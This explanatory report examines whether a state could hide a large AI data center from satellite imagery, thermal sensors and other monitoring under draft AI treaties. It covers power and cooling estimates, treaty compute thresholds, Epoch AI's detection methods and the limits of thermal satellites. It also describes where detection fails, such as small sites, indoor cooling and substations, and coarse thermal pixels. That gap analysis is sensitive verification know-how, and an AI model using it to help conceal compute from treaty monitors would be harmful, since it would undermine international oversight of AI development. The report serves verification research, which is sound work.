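# Can a Large AI Data Center Be Hidden from Satellites, Heat Sensors and Grid Monitoring?

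## What is a covert AI data center, and who would look for it?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. It is covert when an agreement limiting AI development requires a state to report it to other states and the state does not. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one. The drafts mostly rely on controlling hardware, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips that must be housed and powered. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight sets of proposals and concluded that the search for hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrinks. If it fails, inspectors will see only the chips that states choose to show them.

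### Inside the building

An AI data center does its computing on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Accelerators sit in servers, and servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI. A rack in a non-AI data center commonly draws about 10 kW.

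Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Air can't carry that much heat out of such a small space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to outdoor refrigerating machines called chillers. Some chillers feed evaporative cooling towers, while others pull outside air over their coils. A substation and transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the servers can use, and diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which serves the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of these generators.

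The network requires a dense layout because copper cable between racks works only up to about 3 meters, and the optical links for the first layer of switches reach roughly 50 meters. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design for 8,192 accelerators in which 256 switches near the racks connect to 36 larger ones that link the whole cluster.

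Distance matters because thousands of accelerators train one model together and must pool their results before each new step. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. Epoch AI adds that links between sites create more points of failure, and that a single site needs only one round of permits. However, several sites can use spare power that no single location could supply. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, but they think power shortages may push companies to split training runs across sites. Epoch AI's best guess was that one-site training would stay the norm until about 2027. How well training works across many small sites is a separate question from whether a large one can be hidden.

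### From chips to megawatts

Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines that capacity as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A newer chip may count as several H100e.

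A data center's electricity use can be measured as IT power, which is what the computing equipment alone uses, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and everything else on the site. Both are given in megawatts (MW). An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. To include the processors, switches and storage around it, Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82, a figure taken from the specifications of Nvidia's own H100 server, which gives about 1.3 kW of IT power per chip. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50 percent higher, or about 1.5 to 1.9 kW per chip at full load.

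For rough estimates, people round the power requirement to 1 kW per H100e, as Koopmanschap and Barten do when they equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW. The rounding matters more at 100,000 H100e, where published figures range from 100 to 200 MW. Teague and colleagues put the chips alone at 70 MW, the chips with their servers and switches at about 150 MW, and a cluster of denser, newer hardware at perhaps 200 MW. xAI's Colossus, the world's leading AI cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip.

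Much of the disagreement is over what to count as part of "the data center". Some estimates include only the chips, some include whole servers and some include everything inside the site fence. Epoch AI now reports these layers separately. Cooling design affects the whole-site figure. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalog have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility capacity, an average overhead of 30 percent, though individual sites vary. Idle time and maintenance hold average power use to between 60 and 80 percent of the maximum, so a site's average meter reading should be lower than its nameplate capacity.

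The age of the chips makes the largest difference over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, for a site in Nebraska, estimates 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power today, or 1.2 kW per H100e. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each. Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the electricity needed for a fixed number of H100e, and the heat they give off, would halve in a little under two and a half years. If a treaty set its limit in H100e, a data center at that limit would therefore need a smaller building and give off less heat as time passed, at least in a state that could still get new chips.

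The largest AI data centers now draw more than 1,000 MW each, as much as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A covert site of 10,000 H100e would need about a hundredth of that.

### A site missing from the register

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed version of the scenario. In it, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each party must locate all its sizable clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. It then submits a register of the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and connections to one another, which it updates at least every 90 days. Inspectors can visit the declared sites. If an undeclared building comes under suspicion, a party can seek a short-notice visit, called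 a challenge inspection.

If a party leaves a data center off the register, checks at the declared sites will not reveal it. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates two tasks. Verifiers have to establish that declared computing went to permitted uses, and that no party has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A challenge inspection could establish in an afternoon whether a suspected site is a data center, since the inside of one is unmistakable, but inspectors first need to know where the site is.

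If the agreement tracked every new accelerator from the factory onward, a covert site could hold only chips that existed before the agreement began, leaving smuggling aside. Koopmanschap and Barten use this to estimate a rough upper limit on the number of chips available to covert sites. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This limit seems unreliable, because a chip's owner can be known when its location isn't, and the facilities Epoch AI had identified held only 15 percent of the total. A government that meant to cheat could pressure an owner already in the database to provide chips.

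Arms control has never required certainty, though. The United States has deemed a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. By that standard, an AI agreement could still be verifiable if monitors missed a site, provided the site was too small to matter or was discovered before it had finished anything useful. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) similarly calls for warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

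### How big is "significant"?

One draft would allow training runs 1,000 times as large as another would. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, all from 2025. Some limits apply to the speed of a cluster and convert directly into H100e. Others apply to the total number of operations in a training run. The power figures below assume 1 kW per H100e.

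| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban on clusters above | Ban on training runs above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e (16 kW) | none given | 10²⁴ operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 H100e (0.1 MW) | about 10,000 H100e (10 MW) | 10²⁷ operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 H100e (1 MW) | about 100,000 H100e (100 MW) | 10²⁷ operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | none given | 10²⁵ operations |

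Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and use about as much electricity as 16 American homes. Scher and colleagues chose a number this low partly to stop cheaters from combining many small, unmonitored clusters for a large training run, while still leaving hobbyists alone. A hidden cluster of that size would breach their agreement but would be legal under *Keep the Future Human*, as would one fifty times larger.

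Whether a hidden site could break a limit on training runs also depends on how long it operates. A site with 10,000 H100e running at 40 percent of their rated speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but it would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site ten times the size would still need most of a year. The same building could therefore break one agreement within days and be nearly useless for breaking another, so any claim that monitors can or cannot find "a covert data center" depends on which agreement the speaker has in mind. Better algorithms also let a developer reach a given capability with less computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the parties would have to lower their thresholds over the years. Lowering a threshold would not help outside observers detect smaller sites, because that depends on their instruments.

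### Who looks, and with what

Rival governments would be the first to look, using what treaties call national technical means, a state's own ways of watching others without their help. The Congressional Research Service lists photographic satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, all of which work from outside the other state's territory and would operate with or without a treaty. Article XII of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each party to use such means to check the other's compliance, and Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center, counts that treaty and its companion agreement as the first to protect monitoring satellites. The later SALT II treaty relied largely on these means, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Inspections Without Inspectors*. Those agreements covered missiles and their launchers, whereas a data center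 would have to be picked out from a whole economy of warehouses, factories and other data centers.

The channels open to a searcher are these:

- Photographic satellites, the best commercial ones resolving details under a meter across, which can pick out chillers and substations.
- Thermal infrared imagery, meaning pictures made from the heat that surfaces give off.
- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud.
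- Aircraft and drones, which see more finely than satellites but need access to the airspace.
- Electricity data, from a cooperating utility or from espionage, in which a searcher would look for a large load that hardly varies between day and night.
- Interception of communications, and intrusion into computer networks.
- Human sources: employees, contractors, neighbors, and people who answer questions in formal interviews.
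- Paper trails such as customs records, chip sales, building permits and large payments.

Wasil and colleagues extend the term "national technical means" to include whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, because a state can use these without the suspect's consent. The draft treaty limits the term to remote sensing, cyber and signals collection.

Researchers disagree more about which channels deserve trust. Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on satellites for large sites. Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust supplements, and include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work in their six main layers of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance and only two include interception. Two of the eight, those of Aguirre and of Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measure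 for finding hidden sites.

Private researchers also look for data centers, and they have shown how much anyone can learn from purchased images and public filings. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports, outside databases and social media posts, then uses satellite imagery to work out a site's size. Success at measuring data centers that their owners have advertised is weak evidence that researchers could find a secret one.

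Some strategists want rival states to restrain one another without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sees a rival closing in on AI dominance sabotages the rival's project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by missile. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter the attempt. A saboteur has to know where the computers are, so MAIM also depends on finding hidden data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, partly because frontier data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the scheme's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

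A mistake is also more dangerous without a treaty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips for a national cloud computing program and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Under a treaty, inspectors could check what the chips are for. Without one, the United States might sabotage the program, and China might retaliate.

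## What do satellite photographs show of an ordinary AI data center?

A large AI data center is easy to recognize from above when its owner isn't hiding it. Anyone with a sharp enough picture can count the cooling units outside and estimate how much electricity the site can use, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Finding the site without a tip is much harder, and a picture of the roof doesn't show whose chips are under it. The best public evidence on this is Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how the group compiles it.

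### Finding a candidate

The researchers usually start with a public lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they browsed Google Earth images of the county until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When browsing doesn't work, they use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives the address.

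Analysts occasionally find a data center they weren't looking for. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they came across two more sites, one Amazon's and one Microsoft's. This was close to a search without leads, except that they already expected to find a data center in that park.

To tell an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three things outside the building:

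- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls.
- Backup generators, which are smaller boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States is usually a gray slab with metal frames and transformers standing on it.

The pattern varies by country and company. Chinese substations are often inside a building, so only the cables show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 guide by a trained imagery analyst, notes that substations are also often indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. It also warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve somebody else. A big flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

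An analyst needs images with pixels no more than 50 centimeters wide to pick out a data center's main features, and pixels smaller than 30 centimeters to see the small fans on some chillers. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which can show cleared land and new buildings but not fans. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million, so private researchers need to know roughly where to look before buying images. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay by the square kilometer, but it would still need people or software to examine the images.

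### From fans to megawatts

Cooling equipment is the main clue because almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. In *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group wants to know a site's power first because it can then estimate computing capacity and cost. The group often has little direct information about power, so it has to estimate it from the cooling equipment.

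The analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans, 24 on each unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A cooling tower has a few large ones, several meters across. A dry cooler, which blows air over coils of warm liquid without refrigerating it, also has fans on top. Confusing these types can badly distort a power estimate. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the "towers" were actually air-cooled condensers. The researchers noticed the mistake because the estimate was so implausible, but they might have missed an error of 30 percent.

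Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the site lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

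Two short formulas turn cooling into electricity:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat the units also remove from power supplies and lighting, which aren't part of IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to the computing equipment's. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

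To convert power into computing capacity, Epoch AI has to guess which chips a site uses. It keeps a record of which companies have bought which accelerators, and assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. Dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives their speed. If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can instead calculate IT power from that number, and it trusts the result more than an estimate based on the site's cooling fans.

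Analysts also check their estimates against local permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often buy enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, although this is less and less common at the largest sites. For the power of each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. A government hiding a data center would presumably not put its permits online, so searchers could not use this check there.

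### Eagle Mountain, Utah

Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* (2026) covers a typical large site, two buildings in a Utah town with chips that Meta owns and uses. Land clearing began in October 2023. By September 8, 2025, both buildings were up, but construction equipment and unfinished ground still surrounded them, and colored smears had appeared over a few of the cooling fans. Many satellite cameras record each color at a slightly different moment, so only spinning blades leave these smears. Because only a few fans were spinning, Epoch AI concluded that Meta was testing the equipment. An image from the start of May 2026 showed smears over many fans and cars parked at the entrances. Epoch AI took this as strong evidence that both buildings were running.

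The cooling units are dry coolers. Epoch AI estimates 133 MW of IT power from the cooling model and regulatory filings. Its two default multipliers would put facility power between 160 and 186 MW. Epoch infers that the chips are Nvidia B300s, with a combined speed of 3.00 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the site is equivalent to about 151,000 H100s.

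The entry also gives a capital cost of $5.0 billion, which Epoch AI calculates by assuming $38 billion for each gigawatt of IT power. The computing figure depends just as heavily on the choice of chip. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in northern China, provides an estimated 81,000 H100e from 170 MW. With equally inefficient chips, Eagle Mountain's 133 MW would support only about 63,000 H100e, and the buildings could look the same from above.

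Timing is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that operations began on December 7, 2025, by adding 90 days to the date of the September image. Epoch's two high-resolution pictures of the site are 235 days apart. At 40 percent of its rated 8-bit speed, the site would need about 97 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, the most that *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would allow in a training run. In 16-bit arithmetic, which runs half as fast, it would need about 194 days. A monitor with only those two pictures could therefore have missed an entire run that broke this limit. Buying images every month would mostly solve this problem, except in cloudy regions.

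### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, because the same machine removes more or less heat depending on how its operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. When it could only compare the model's predictions with other figures, such as power estimates based on the number of chips, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Eagle Mountain, that means an 80 percent chance that the real number is between 95 and 186 MW.

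These comparisons probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Its largest error was bigger before the researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data. The results also come from sites with enough published information to check the estimates. xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis had a published capacity of 300 MW, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for it ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW.

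Even a rough count can expose a false statement. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at xAI's second Memphis site, which was supposed to have reached 1 GW. (Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 1,246 MW.) For a treaty, a factor-of-two error matters most at sites near the limit. If an agreement banned clusters above 10 MW, Eagle Mountain would be far above the limit even with that error, but the parties could argue over whether a site that appeared to use 8 MW was in violation.

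The method doesn't work for some buildings because they lack the main visual clue, cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, though the company isn't trying to hide anything. It can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it. Water-cooled chillers are also generally indoors. When Epoch AI launched the catalog, it wrote that massive chillers are hard to hide, which is true of the sites where they stand outside. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as racks use more power.

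### What the catalog covers

In November 2025 the catalog had 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, the share Koopmanschap and Barten used. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The count reached 96 in November and 99 by the end of that month. On December 3 Epoch AI estimated the catalog's share at 46 percent, though with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The 13 sites added since September raised the share by only about two percentage points, partly because the world's total capacity was also growing.

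Much of the missing half of AI computing may be in buildings that Epoch AI has not tried to find, so the gap does not show that satellites miss half of all AI computing. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, though it includes smaller ones outside the United States. With some exceptions, it leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, whatever chips they hold. It also says that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

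The 46 percent isn't a success rate for satellite searches, because so many of the leads came from the data centers' owners or the press. Epoch AI didn't set out to measure that rate, which would require giving searchers a region they had read nothing about, then counting the data centers they missed and the other buildings they flagged by mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists says in its guide that photographic imagery is poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since even huge ones may look too generic, and that automated detection is still mostly an idea. In the Mississippi case, knowing the county and the company was enough for Epoch AI to find the buildings, which suggests that the difficulty depends a great deal on the size of the search area. A monitoring agency with a similar hint from an informant or an intercepted message could probably do the same, at least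 for a building that looked like the owner's others.

A searcher would also find many data centers unrelated to the violation. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, counted 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest class, operating in the United States between May 2024 and April 2025. Their average capacity was about 40 MW, four times what a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need. These data centers serve ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and both uses require cooling and power equipment.

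### What is under the roof

The amount of cooling offers some evidence of AI use. Huawei's builders cleared land for three zones at Horinger at the same time, in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) treats two of them as AI facilities because they later gained the cooling capacity typical of AI work, while the third did not. But cooling capacity indicates only how much heat the owner expects, and other dense computing gives off heat too. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, claim that much of the campus is specialized for AI because Huawei's own documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. They also think the campus probably serves a mix of customers. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips there using a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the area are occupied, a figure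 that no satellite could check.

Ownership is often a guess as well. The data center company QTS is building a site a few miles from Meta's buildings, in the same Utah town, that should eventually have 304 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* lists Meta as both owner and user of the chips, but labels both entries "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia whose chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) owns the chips at Colossus 2 but shares them with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. A photograph of the site would look the same if SpaceXAI used every chip itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that Epoch AI estimated how much computing five leading developers use mainly from their power disclosures, financial filings and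 analysts' estimates, with its own analysis of data centers as one more input.

Photographs also reveal little about what the chips are doing. Spinning fans and parked cars indicate that a building is in use, but the fans spin whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for the public. Most of the draft agreements limit training, so photographs of a busy data center wouldn't show whether its owner was breaking the rules.

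Smaller clusters can also share a building with other equipment. The website Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's records, lists an xAI cluster in Atlanta with about 11,500 H100 equivalents and 17 MW of power. Other tenants use the same building, so an analyst can't tell how much of the outdoor cooling equipment serves xAI. *A Narrow Path* would ban a cluster of that size.

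## Can the waste heat be hidden?

A data center can't avoid giving off heat, but the heat is harder to recognize from space than its quantity suggests. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite can show which parts of a known site are running, but no thermal camera seems to have found a data center that the searchers didn't already know about in any published test.

### Where 100 MW has to go

Because energy is conserved, practically all the electricity that enters a data center must leave it as heat. Cooling equipment only moves that heat. *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers Through Grade-Matched Cooling and Corridor Screening* (2026) explains that cooling fans and compressors do more work as the heat load grows. The electricity they use also becomes heat, so the facility must release heat equal to its full power use.

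One equation gives the flow of air or water needed to carry the heat away:

Heat per second = volume per second × heat capacity per cubic meter × temperature rise

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If air leaves the cooling units 10 degrees warmer than it entered, a site drawing 100 MW (100 million joules a second) has to blow out about 8,300 cubic meters every second. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat per cubic meter, so 4.8 cubic meters a second can carry away the same heat while warming only 5 degrees. Evaporation needs much less water, because each kilogram that turns to vapor absorbs about 2.4 million joules. Removing 100 MW by evaporation alone takes about 3,600 cubic meters of water a day.

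| Where the heat goes | Flow for 100 MW | Flow for 10 MW | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 10 degrees | 8,300 m³ a second | 830 m³ a second | Banks of fans, warm metal |
| River or lake water, warmed by 5 degrees | 4.8 m³ a second | 0.48 m³ a second | Intake, pumps, outfall, a warm patch in the water |
| Evaporated water | 3,600 m³ a day | 360 m³ a day | Cooling towers, a large water supply, white plumes in cold weather |

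The 10-degree rise is realistic. Researchers at Arizona State University drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four air-cooled data centers near Phoenix, drawing 36 to 169 MW. According to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), the cooling units blow out air 8 to 14 degrees warmer than the surroundings. Air downwind averaged only 0.7 to 0.9 degrees warmer than air upwind, and the researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 meters from the site. An inspector could use such a car to check a suspect building, but searching a whole country this way would be impractical.

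If the air moves at 5 meters a second, fans moving 8,300 cubic meters a second need about 1,700 square meters of openings, roughly a quarter of a soccer field. Analysts count these fans and their housings in ordinary photographs.

Evaporative cooling produces a weaker infrared signal because much of the heat leaves as vapor instead of hot air. But the site needs a steady supply of water, about as much as 3,000 American homes use. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) reports that evaporative cooling accounts for most of the water that data centers consume on site and that water use is hard to measure. An outsider would probably need the water company's records to notice the site's water use, except in a desert, where the pipeline or wells might stand out.

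### What a thermal camera picks up

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer one gives off more. At 27°C, a perfect emitter radiates about 460 watts per square meter, and each extra degree adds about 6 watts. A thermal sensor measures part of this radiation, and software estimates the surface's temperature from that measurement.

The American Landsat satellites measure near 11 and 12 micrometers, close to where surfaces at everyday temperatures radiate most strongly. HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu, measures at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers. Surfaces radiate much less there, but the radiation grows by about 4 percent for each degree of warming, compared with 1.5 percent at 11 micrometers. By day, the camera also picks up reflected sunlight. Teague and colleagues add that HotSat-2 can't measure absolute sea temperatures, because correcting for water vapor in the atmosphere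 requires comparing two longer wavelengths. That limitation matters less when looking for a warm machine beside a cool one in the same image.

Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use, so a satellite detects very little of the 8,300 cubic meters of warm air leaving the site each second. It detects solid surfaces the air has warmed, such as coils and fan housings, and transformers, which generate their own heat. NASA LCLUC's *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature* (2026) makes the same distinction in Indian cities, where researchers had to estimate air temperatures from surface temperatures because satellites don't measure the air people feel.

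Materials also differ in emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a surface gives off at the same temperature. If two roofs are both at 27°C but have emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90, then, ignoring reflected sky radiation, an instrument that assumes the same emissivity for both would read them about 4°C apart. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity, so a hot metal roof can appear cold.

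Large pixels also make waste heat harder to spot, because each pixel records the average of everything inside it. A patch of equipment 20 meters square and 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings covers 400 square meters, or 4 percent of a pixel 100 meters wide, so it raises the pixel's reading by only 0.4 degrees. Landsat's detectors are sensitive enough to register that, but neighboring pixels of grass, asphalt and roofing already differ by several degrees, so nobody would notice the extra 0.4 without knowing what the pixel should have read.

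A 10 MW site would be harder to detect. Its fan openings would total about 170 square meters. If they were 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings, they would raise a Landsat pixel's temperature reading by less than 0.2 degrees.

### The satellites now in orbit

The same 20-meter patch looks very different to the thermal satellites now working:

| Satellites | Pixel width | Effect of the warm patch | Time between visits |
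|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.4 degrees in one pixel | 8 days for the pair |
| constellr SkyBee-1 and -2 | 30 m | 4.4 degrees in one pixel | Typically 1.5 days |
| SatVu HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 10 degrees in about 33 pixels | Varies with customers' orders |

USGS's *Landsat 8–9 Geometric and Radiometric Calibration and Characterization* gives the 100-meter figure. Each Landsat satellite passes over the same place every 16 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), so the two together pass over it every eight days. USGS's *Latest in Landsat November 2025* (2025) reports that Landsat 9 briefly stopped collecting images in October 2025 but has since resumed.

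The German company constellr launched two satellites in January and June 2025, and ESA's *constellr Overview* lists another for the third quarter of 2026. According to the British trade association BARSC, constellr says software can sharpen its 30-meter images to 10 meters. SatVu's HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and began commercial work in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

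More thermal satellites should follow. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* describes a planned fleet of ten that could visit a site up to 20 times a day. In September 2026, Hydrosat (2026) announced Osiris, a set of thermal satellites meant to cover wide areas daily. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the company is also developing sharper thermal cameras for government surveillance. Spy satellites may already do better than any of these, but governments don't publish their thermal resolution.

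Frequent satellite passes won't necessarily help with a search. Each SatVu image covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of China once would take 600,000 of them. Landsat covers wide areas cheaply, but its images are too coarse to show the equipment. The constellr satellites fall between the two in coverage and detail. A 30-meter pixel that reads 4 degrees warmer than expected is worth a closer look, though many factories would produce the same reading.

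### A heat island made of roofs and parking lots

One widely reported study seems to show that even very blurry thermal images can reveal data centers. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) examined satellite temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a grid with 500-meter cells, around 8,472 data centers outside dense cities. The land surface was on average 2 degrees warmer after a data center began operating than in the years before, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 degrees. They measured some warming as far as 10 kilometers away. If waste heat caused this warming, a searcher could find hidden data centers by looking for new warm spots on free temperature maps.

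Waste heat almost certainly didn't cause the jump in temperature. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification company, writes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026) that most of the sites were about 10 to 20 MW, too small to account for the jump. He thinks the concrete roofs and parking lots explain the warming by themselves.

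On a sunny day, roofs and asphalt are at least 20 degrees hotter than grass, according to the blogger Andy Masley. A 500-meter cell covers 250,000 square meters, so 25,000 square meters of new roof and paving would raise its average temperature by 2 degrees, even with the computers switched off. Masley also calculated that if all the heat from a 100 MW site reached the ground within 1.6 kilometers, which is impossible, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts. An outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for every degree it warms, so the ground would warm by about a degree. Masley guesses that 2 to 5 percent of the heat reaches the ground in that area, which would warm it by a few hundredths of a degree.

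Masley's explanation doesn't fully account for why temperatures jumped when the data centers opened, since the buildings must have gone up earlier. Masley first suggested that builders finish the roofs and parking lots last, then withdrew the part about roofs and admitted to being puzzled. The opening dates in the database may be unreliable. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since operators usually switch on their servers over months or years.

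A new warm spot on a coarse map probably means a new building, but a searcher can't tell from the warm spot alone whether the building is a data center, because a warehouse would produce one too.

### What the Rockdale picture showed

Sharper images are much more useful once somebody knows where to point the camera. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-meter pixels. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stood out as warm, and SatVu said the image showed which parts of the site were running and which were idle. An ordinary photograph can show that a building has chillers, but not always whether they are working, especially at night.

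The site is a bitcoin mine, full of computers that earn cryptocurrency by repeating simple calculations. Like an AI data center, it uses a lot of electricity all the time, so the picture is reasonable evidence that thermal cameras can detect that sort of equipment, and equally good evidence that their images can't be used to tell one sort of computing from another. SatVu gave no power figure for Rockdale and no operator's record to confirm which parts were running.

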